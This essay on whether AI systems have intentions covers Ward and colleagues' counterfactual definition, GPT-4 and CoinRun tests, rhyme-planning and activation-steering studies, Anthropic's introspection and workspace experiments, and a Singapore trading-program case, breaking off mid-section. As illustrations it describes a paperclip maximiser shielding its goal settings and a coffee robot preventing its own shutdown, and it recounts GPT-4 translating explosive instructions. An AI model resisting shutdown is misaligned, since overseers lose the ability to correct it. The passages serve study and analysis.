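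If the maximiser has intentions but no experience, it is unclear whether switching it off would harm it. On experience-based views of welfare, it would not, because a life can go well or badly only through how it feels to live it. On desire-based views, things go badly for someone when what they want does not happen, even if they never notice, so preventing the paperclips could harm a machine with real desires. A human case raises a problem for desire-based views. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping the stranger would recover, and never learning that they did. It seems odd to say that the recovery makes one's own life go better. If desire theorists respond by counting only desires whose fulfilment the person experiences, an unconscious machine has no welfare to lose. David Leech Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*,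 expects that people would have compelling moral reasons to treat an unconscious agent more like a thermostat than like a human being, even if they agreed that it had intentions.

Anderson also argues that a machine must matter morally before it can have real intentions. He imagines an unconscious robot, Robby, built to mine a medicinal compound on one planet. Its owner moves it to another planet, where its detector happens to respond to an industrial solvent, and fits translation devices between its language system and its voice and microphones. Robby's internal sentences are still about medicine, but everyone hears it talk about solvent. Anderson thinks there is no principled way to say whether the devices are part of Robby, and so no fact about which substance it wants. He then imagines a woman, Sally, who has been kidnapped and tricked in the same way, so that she mines the solvent while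 believing she is growing flowers. She clearly wants to grow flowers, and he thinks this is definite only because her situation matters to her and she matters to us. A functionalist can instead say it is definite because Sally would stop mining and protest if she learned the truth. If Robby would also stop mining on learning that there was no medicine in the ground, that would be evidence that it had been trying to find medicine, even if it didn't matter morally.

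## A game-playing agent and GPT-4: testing for intention by changing what is guaranteed

Another way to find out whether Robby, the mining robot, was mining to get medicine would be to tell it that its owner already had all the medicine he would ever need. If Robby kept mining, it was probably not doing so for the medicine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this kind of change. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have become just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome.

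Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to burn the garage, so he intended to collect the money. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. This agrees with the usual view that the man who pumps poisoned water foresees the deaths but does not intend them.

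The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee may have to find beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends each of these steps, because it could skip any that were going to happen anyway. The paperclip maximiser likewise intended to protect its goal settings. Spending a year protecting them scored 81 million paperclips. If the settings had been protected anyway, building the extension instead would have scored 5 + 0.9 × 135 = 126.5 million.

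Ward and colleagues set out to define only the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future. They considered belief-desire-intention logics unsuitable for machine learning because these logics usually treat intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning.

### The formal condition

Sometimes no single reason is enough. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. The full definition allows several outcomes to be guaranteed together, but only as many as needed, which excludes the mailing list. It also allows them to be guaranteed in some circumstances and not others.

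Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ a policy that it could have followed instead. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which they are guaranteed. Utility is a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. The agent intended the outcomes in Y, in the circumstances W, if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed in W as π would have made it,

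and if no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the inequality. The expectations come from the agent's own model of the world, so its intentions depend on its beliefs.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an app that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. Users watch any video that matches their preference or is addictive, and the app's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose the app shows everyone addictive videos when it could have shown everyone comedy.

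- Always addictive: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.
- Always comedy: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Always comedy, with drama fans guaranteed to watch: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

If drama fans were certain to watch, showing everyone comedy would be as good for the app as showing addictive videos. Without that guarantee, showing everyone comedy is worse. So when the user was a drama fan, the app intended the user to watch. Repeating the test with drama in place of comedy shows that the app also intended comedy fans to watch.

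Some users may also fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The app does not intend these users to watch, because it would gain the same utility whatever it showed them. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner implied the reverse, that the only watching the app intended was by users who fell asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, agents intend only outcomes that their decisions cause in their own model of the world, and that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. Engineers can therefore rule out some intentions from a diagram of the system without knowing any probabilities.

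The result depends on which alternatives are compared. The app could have shown each user the kind of video that user prefers, which also scores 1 with nothing guaranteed. Comparing the app's actual policy with this one reveals no intended outcome. The definition can therefore explain why the app did not show everyone comedy, but not why it got people hooked when it could have pleased them. In this example there is no reason for that choice, since both policies are equally good for the app.

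### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers usually cannot read a neural network's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that needs neither. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it switches to a different policy once that outcome is guaranteed. If Γ(M) is the policy that the agent adopts in environment M, the condition is

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W),

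where Y and W must again be as small as possible.

A theorem shows that the two definitions agree for any robustly optimal agent, meaning one that adopts the best policy after every possible change to its environment, provided that it follows π rather than π′ only when π is strictly better. Guaranteeing the outcomes that π would have produced does not change π's score. If an optimal agent then switches to π′, π′ must now score at least as well as π, which is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, if π′ scores higher once those outcomes are guaranteed, an optimal agent will switch to it.

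The extra condition matters when options tie, as in the video app example. If drama fans are guaranteed to watch, comedy and addictive videos both score 1. An app indifferent between them might keep showing addictive videos, and so fail the behavioural test while meeting the original definition.

### A coin and a banana

In the video game CoinRun, the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers including Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah had studied agents that learned the game from levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of one of these agents, it continued to the end of the level. An agent trained with the coin in many different places stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

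The two agents would look much the same in a level with the coin at the far right, so the change reveals a difference that watching ordinary play would not. The guarantee is only approximate, though, because the agent still has to reach the coin. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check every combination of outcomes. Strictly, they showed that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

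They then tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic to it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get the user to seek medical help.

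In another scenario, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed. If the user had suggested an apple, it approved of apples but kept hinting at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The apple case is a control, showing that GPT-4 did not stop hinting at the mention of just any fruit. In a harder version, the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and then towards "banana", as an agent would if it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

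These demonstrations are few, and in the banana game the researchers supplied the goal. They are most convincing as examples of how to apply the test.

### A translation that confuses the test

Ward and colleagues also report a dialogue in which the test gives an odd result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the response, so a naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

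Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. They compare this to a well-known philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who, unknown to him, is his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, and GPT-4 would not have intended to teach anyone about explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the word "C-4" may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, they think GPT-4 may have informed the user intentionally.

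Even on the second explanation, the changed response is poor evidence of an intention to inform, because a model that translates whatever it receives would behave the same way until a word triggered a refusal. The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named an explosive. A control could separate the two by naming C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 also refused that request, the guarantee would not explain the refusal. Any test that changes the wording of a prompt can have the same problem, since a sentence that establishes one fact usually conveys others.

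### Later tests and measures

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, using multiple-choice questions. In one, a user has a headache, and the options include recommending a painkiller and recommending rest. A second version adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model shows an intention to help if it picks a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second time. Because a model may change its answer at random, the researchers measured how consistently each model adapted over many questions. GPT-4 and the largest models from several other families scored close to perfect, while the smallest models did worst.

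Another set of questions offered unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get their job. No model consistently chose such means when the goal required them and dropped them when it did not. The researchers warn that multiple-choice questions are a narrow basis for ascribing intentions. They also note that the test is circular, since GPT-4 wrote the questions it later answered.

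The low scores of small models are hard to interpret, because a model might fail to adapt because it lacks the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues try to separate ability from willingness by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities when a larger task calls for them. They find that most models are not fully goal-directed in this sense.

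Other measures assess how well a goal explains behaviour as a whole. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues calculate how accurately a utility function predicts what a system does, allowing for any level of competence. This is similar to the comparison between agents and devices. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera ask whether a policy is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba proposes a graded "intention quotient" for working out after an accident whether a system acted intentionally.

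All these measures start from behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such methods run into difficulty when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. A system may also seem to have no goal when it is only misinformed about its surroundings.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, addressed that last problem by looking inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Removing the door is close to Ward's test, because it guarantees what the key was for. By that standard,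 the model had usually fetched the key in order to get through. But in mazes without a door, 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from text to associate keys with progress in games.

They also trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred, with about 70% of squares correct, but they usually placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal, but the evidence is weak because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze, so some matches will occur by chance. The researchers also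 managed to change the model's moves only by altering the activity in all its layers at once, so they have not established that the model steers by the reconstructed map.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, a follow-up, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three failures in which the model chose to walk into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They also estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its apparent beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. These figures are rough, because the estimate of what the model valued predicted only 45% of its moves in new cases, even after reasoning. But a model that sometimes fails to act on its apparent beliefs is not robustly optimal, so its behaviour is a less reliable guide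 to its intentions than the theorem would suggest.

### Whether every adaptive system passes

Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts, which "covers a very broad range of systems". A thermostat, for example, would leave the boiler off if the neighbours' heating kept the room at 20°C anyway. By their definition, it therefore seems to intend to warm the room when it turns the boiler on.

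If the thermostat has not changed its policy, as a defender can argue, then neither has GPT-4. The thermostat's rule is still to switch the boiler on below 19.5°C, and only the temperature is different. Nobody retrained GPT-4 between the two conversations about the heart attack, so it also applied the same rule to a different input. Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as a description of the environment and the answer as GPT-4's policy for that environment, though they admit that it is unclear how well terms such as "agent" and "policy" fit language models. If a new answer to a new prompt counts as a change of policy, a new switch position at a new temperature seems to count as one too.

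Ward and colleagues' better reply is that systems differ in how much they adapt, and that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. The thermostat is far from robustly optimal, since it can't adapt even to having its heater swapped for a cooler. GPT-4 adapts to a much wider range of changes, and Ward and colleagues argue that it is close enough to robustly optimal for the theorem to apply approximately. This answers the objection if an investigator makes many different changes and the system adapts sensibly to nearly all of them. One or two dialogues are not enough, because a very simple device could pass those.

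A system could also pass the test by following familiar patterns. In ordinary texts, once an ambulance is on its way, people move on to what the patient should do in the meantime. A program that continued such texts would give GPT-4's two answers even if nothing inside it represented the patient getting help. Against this, Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any system that adapts nearly optimally must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. Adapting to a very wide range of changes would then also be evidence of representation. How far actual language models adapt in this way is an empirical question, and GPT-OSS-20B's walks into walls suggest that it falls short.

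Both versions of this definition deliberately allow for agents that don't plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends a similar position about programs that learn from reward which actions to take but never plan. If training made an action more likely because the action tended to bring about a rewarded outcome, the program could count as wanting that outcome and believing that the action would produce it. The paper raises the question of whether this stretches the idea of belief too far.

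Ward and colleagues' definition also largely leaves out commitment. They say that they capture it, since choosing a policy settles an agent's future actions. But the maximiser that chooses afresh at every step could meet their definition each time, so their test can't detect the kind of settled plan that Bratman described.

The definition also applies regardless of where a goal came from, so GPT-4 could intend the user to say "banana" even though the researchers gave it that goal. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the same definition but assesses intent from an algorithm's design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Applied this way, the test may reveal the developers' intentions rather than the program's.

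### No mention of consciousness

Ward and colleagues call their first definition "subjective", meaning that it depends on the agent's own causal model and utilities. Neither definition refers to experience. If Anna's sister were certain to arrive at her house on Friday, Anna would cancel the 9:14, and so would her zombie duplicate. The test therefore gives the same result for both, so its results for CoinRun and GPT-4 cannot settle whether intending requires experience.

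*From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) includes Ward's definition of intention in a study of "self-consciousness" in language models. It places intention under global availability, which is close to access consciousness, but the definition is still about policies and utilities.

A footnote in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* mentions another approach. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel introduced the term "belief\*" for a state that involves the behavioural and cognitive dispositions of a belief but need not involve any experience. Researchers could likewise report that GPT-4 had an "intention\*" to get the user to call for help, and leave open whether it also had an intention.

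## A language model that chooses its rhyme in advance: states that resemble intentions

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for a state that represents an outcome before the model reaches it, then alter that state to see what changes. Rhyming couplets suit this method because the last word has to rhyme with the first line, and the words before it have to lead to it.

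### A rabbit before the second line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models produce text one token at a time, so Claude might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have chosen "rabbit" early and written towards it.

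A model's activity at each token is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The researchers used a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to break these lists into "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. They could then turn a feature up or down and have Claude write the line again.

According to the summary of the experiment in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing them made Claude end on other rhymes much more often and changed the rest of the line too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a direction for a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", made Claude end the line on that word.

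The changes in the middle of the line are the best evidence of planning, because a state that only made "rabbit" more likely at the last moment would have left "like a starving" unchanged. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

### The same question for 23 other models

Maar and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper method that would work on models anyone can download. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and collected 105 first lines for each. To push a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed

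steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines).

They added this vector to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line normally. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

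The team tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When steered toward a new rhyme, nearly all of them produced it about as often as they had produced the original rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were two small models that rhymed badly anyway.

To test whether the second line led up to its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had written this line to end in "trick", it should supply "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance. Every model supplied the expected rhymes more often than chance, and steered lines led to their new rhymes about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

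The steering result alone is weak evidence of planning. In most of these models, the vector worked well only on the last word of the first line, where the activity has to record the word's sound whether or not the model plans ahead. Changing that activity might alter the record of the sound to be matched, rather than a plan for the next line. A person who misheard "wing" as "light" would also write a different second line. The deletion test helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that only stored the sound and chose a rhyme at the end of the line would not be expected to build the middle of the line around it.

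The researchers found a similar effect when models answered questions. When they steered a model from the answer "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, even though the article comes before the noun. In Gemma2 9B, two small components accounted for most of the steering effect in the four couplets the researchers analysed, but contributed little to the choice between "a" and "an". Planning a rhyme and planning an answer therefore seem to depend on different components, at least in that model.

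### A vector that sets a task

A planned rhyme concerns one word, but Eric Todd and colleagues found states that concern a whole type of task. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model can continue with "down" without being told to give opposites. Todd and colleagues isolated a pattern of activity, which they call a function vector, that plays a large part in this. When they inserted it while the model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare". They also found function vectors for translating English into Spanish and for matching countries with their capitals.

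The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses both lines of research in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. He chose them because a function vector and the "rabbit" feature both appear to represent something for the model to do, and both make the model do it, as an intention would at a minimum.

### Williams's five marks

In his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", Williams compares these states with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He doesn't offer the five properties as a definition of intention.

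1. Directive function: the state has the direction of fit of an intention, not of a belief.
2. Distance in time: people can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
3. Abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact movement, while a graduate may intend only to get a well-paid job.
4. Commitment: an intention settles what to do and is stable, as in Bratman's theory.
5. Planning: it guides the choice of further intentions.

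Williams thinks the evidence for distance and abstraction is fairly strong. Claude represented "rabbit" several words before writing it, and a function vector for opposites applies to any word that has one. The distances are short, though. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argued that models could manage brief coordination within a session but probably lacked lasting, nested intentions, such as a lecturer's intention to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of teaching a class. Programs built on later models can plan further ahead by writing out a plan and returning to it, but that plan is in the text, not in an internal state like the one for "rabbit".

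The rhyming case also fits planning fairly well, since the intended ending restricts the words that lead to it. Williams adds that a feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for particular words such as "rabbit", much as wanting to visit a sister makes someone think of trains. Todd and colleagues did not study how function vectors affect one another, so their work provides little evidence either way.

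Both states cause the outputs they represent, which is enough for a directive function if a function is just a causal role. But a proper function also depends on the state's history. While a model learns to predict existing text, it writes nothing, so training rewards a "rabbit" state for helping to predict lines, not for producing them. Later training on the model's own answers could give such a state the function of producing a word. Williams concludes that some models may have states with directive proper functions while others do not.

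A second problem is that the same states can be active while a model processes its prompt, before it writes anything. If the prompt were somebody else's poem, an active "rabbit" feature might be a prediction of how the poet will end the line. People's predictions about others differ from their own plans partly because they carry out only the plans. In a language model, predicting the next word and producing it are the same computation, and a sampling step outside the network turns the prediction into an action. A functionalist can accept this, because a state's role always depends on what it is connected to, but it means that nobody can tell whether a feature is an intention by examining the feature alone.

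### Why commitment is the weakest

According to Williams, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were all active when Claude reached the end of the first line, and all of them seemed to influence both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it. This is more like being tempted by three holidays in the same week than intending to go on one of them. Williams therefore says that these features bias what the model writes without settling it. If the model writes the line ten times, some versions may end on "rabbit" and others on "habit".

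The model seems to lack a state that settles which rhyme it will use. This is a bigger problem than the variation between versions. Developers can make a model write the same line every time by having it always pick the most probable token, but the rival features would still be active inside it. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles the choice. He suspects, however, that the difficulty is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once and a bias is good enough for their tasks.

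One reply is that the text itself does some of the settling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model starts the line with a 70% chance of ending on "rabbit" and a 30% chance of ending on something else. It begins with "His hunger was like a" in 60% of the lines that end on "rabbit" and in 5% of the others. Once it has written those words, the probability of "rabbit" is

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97.

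Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a slight preference can soon become almost irreversible. This is a kind of stability, but it comes from the text already written rather than from a decision. Anna turned down the Saturday shift because she had decided to visit her sister, and would have done so even if she had not yet bought a ticket.

According to the paper's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the result is mixed, because language models have states that resemble human intentions in many "perhaps surprising" respects but differ from them in important ways. Williams doubts that there is a clean yes or no answer to whether models have intentions. He and several co-authors have also argued that at least some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs, so if these models aren't artists, a lack of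 intentions is probably not the reason. Both conclusions can be true only if artistic intentions don't require the full commitment that Bratman described.

### Words put in a model's mouth

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) includes a test of whether models can too. The experimenter showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in Claude's answer with a random word such as "bread". The experimenter then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, and Claude typically replied that it was an accident.

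In other trials, the experimenter planted a pattern representing "bread" in Claude's activity before the forced answer. Claude then tended to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the same pattern later, while Claude was processing the question about the accident, did not have a similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its activity before the word appeared, and not only on how well "bread" suited the sentence.

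The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models, and it occurred only when researchers inserted the pattern into a particular range of layers. Such abilities were unreliable in a separate test in the same study, in which researchers told the models that they might plant a thought and asked whether the models noticed one. Even at the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted thought in only about 20% of trials, though the standard models reported no planted thoughts in 100 trials where there were none. When researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested that it had noticed the thought in only 2 of 50 trials.

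Anthropic's study calls the earlier state a prior "intention", but a prediction would also explain the result. People can likewise notice when a friend says a word they didn't expect. The study suggests that a fairly simple circuit may compare the word in the text with the word that the model's earlier activity had made likely. But when a model writes its own answers, that earlier activity normally produces the word, so the comparison is a reasonable way to tell its own words from someone else's.

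The result is at best a partial success by Anscombe's standard of knowledge without observation. Claude was asked about a word that was already there, and seems to have answered by comparing two records. Its answer was also wrong, because the word came from the experimenter and not from the planted pattern. People make related mistakes too. Patients in Desmurget's study believed they had moved when they had not, and people in choice blindness experiments defend choices they never made. These errors don't show that people lack intentions, so Claude's error doesn't show that Claude lacks them.

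### A workspace inside the model

If intending requires only access consciousness, a model might meet the requirement. According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes accessible when it enters a limited workspace that many of those processes can use.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something similar. They wanted to find the words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in activity would affect the activity from which the model reads off its words:

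J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer).

Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts removes effects that depend on one passage and keeps the layer's general tendency to lead to a word. Patterns of activity that tend to lead to words in this way make up what the team calls the J-space.

The contents of the J-space do much more than prepare speech. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In one, Claude copied out an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, and the J-space contained first 9 and then 7. In another, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. Claude then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when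 it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

In one experiment especially relevant to intention, Claude read about a trip involving croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the representation of France from the early layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. This is closer to commitment than anything in the rhyming study, because a state in the model helped to rule out the obvious answer. However, someone else imposed the commitment, and it lasts for only one reply.

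Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They regard the finding as a landmark but list differences from the brain. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers and gets something like a loop only by reading its own output. Claude also has no body, and a conversation does not change its long-term connections, so they think it probably has no sense of being the same self over time. Intentions as Bratman describes them depend on that kind of continuity, since Anna has to carry out on Saturday what she decided on Monday.

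The J-space result does not show that Claude feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. In another of the invited comments, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on their inner workings, but remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache reject the distinction behind this caution. On their theory, being conscious of something means having it in the workspace, and they expect the supposedly harder question about experience to disappear as scientists explain the details. Someone who accepts this would see the J-space as evidence about the only kind of consciousness there is. Someone who finds zombies conceivable would think a model could have a complete workspace without any experience.

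### Doubts about the evidence

Even if Claude were fully committed to ending on "rabbit", its intention would concern a word, not a listener. People normally speak to do something, such as inform or warn somebody. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. The rhyming study doesn't refute this argument. GPT-4's attempts to make a user say "banana" are more relevant, because they were at least aimed at another person's behavior.

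Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal states with beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile a method, and that such research should be grounded in behaviour. The objection has some force against researchers who only label what they find. Someone who finds that a feature promotes the word "rabbit" and calls it a plan has done much the same as McDermott's programmers, who named a data structure GOAL. But Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the feature, and the model's behaviour changed. Arghal and colleagues likewise combined behaviour with internal maps when they studied a model in a maze. Behaviour on its own can also mislead, as the translation about explosives showed. Friedman and Duede's demand seems right if it is for more varied behavioural evidence, since a handful of altered couplets shows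 very little about what a model would do elsewhere.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations, but find the evidence for robust dispositions to act inconclusive. Robust dispositions matter because an intention should produce appropriate behaviour in many circumstances. Anna will look for a train no matter when someone asks about her weekend or how they word the question. If rewording a request makes a model pursue something else, it is hard to say what the model intended. The largest models in Ward and colleagues' multiple-choice tests were consistent, which partly answers this concern.

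Shea requires that an agent's goals not keep undoing one another, which raises a related doubt about language models. A model can write a speech for a new airport in one conversation and a petition against it in another. If the agent is the model as a whole, it is working against itself. A defender can say that the agent is whatever the model is running in a single conversation, so the two conversations are like two people hired by opposite sides. That removes the incoherence, but it means the agent exists only as long as the conversation does.

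### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in "Role play with large language models" (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. When it writes "I intend to help you", the intention belongs to the character, as Hamlet's intention to avenge his father belongs to Hamlet. The model has learned how such characters talk from an enormous amount of human writing, and it can switch to another character at any time.

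An actor playing a poisoner doesn't intend to poison anyone, but he does intend to say his next line and reach for the cup. A defender of machine intention can make the same distinction. Whether Claude plays a cheerful poet or a gloomy one, a state in the model favours "rabbit" before the line begins, and the defender can attribute that state to whatever produces the performance. Shanahan can reply that an actor has a life outside the theatre and reasons for taking the part, while a language model has no character of its own to return to. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude played another character, its workspace marked the answers as fictional. This suggests that the model distinguishes its usual character from others, though the usual character may also be a role.

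Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to play chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of something, but they argue that it only gives answers that are consistent with one another, while many objects remain possible. If the user gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time. The methods used on rhymes could test this. Researchers could look for a representation of one object before the first question and replace it with another. If the later answers changed to fit the new object, the chatbot would have chosen something before the game began.

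## A trading program in court and AI agents in 2026: intention in law

Courts usually can't wait for researchers to examine a program's internal states before deciding a case. In 2019 and 2020, judges in Singapore had to decide whether to uphold sales that a trading program had made at about 250 times the market price. The answer depended partly on what the seller knew, but no one at the selling company knew about the sales while the program was making them.

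### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore for cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. B2C2, an English company, traded there as a market maker, offering both to buy and to sell and earning the difference between its two prices. Its software did this around the clock, and nobody approved individual trades. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders, had written nearly all of the software.

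The software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen realised that it would stop working if there were ever too few orders for this calculation, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether, the unit of Ethereum. He started with a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoins for one ether, and then to 10.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own market-making program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on its exchange, so by 19 April very few orders were left. The exchange's software used these orders to calculate whether customers who had borrowed ether could still afford to repay it. It flagged two customers who might not be able to, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was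 B2C2's fallback price.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) reports that B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoins. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoins per ether, the sale would have fetched roughly 12.4 bitcoins. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's rules that made a filled order irreversible, and won in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). The appeal judges agreed by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract, but they rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust.

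### The programmer's state of mind

In its main defence, Quoine argued that the customers mistakenly believed they were buying ether at close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew this. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably.

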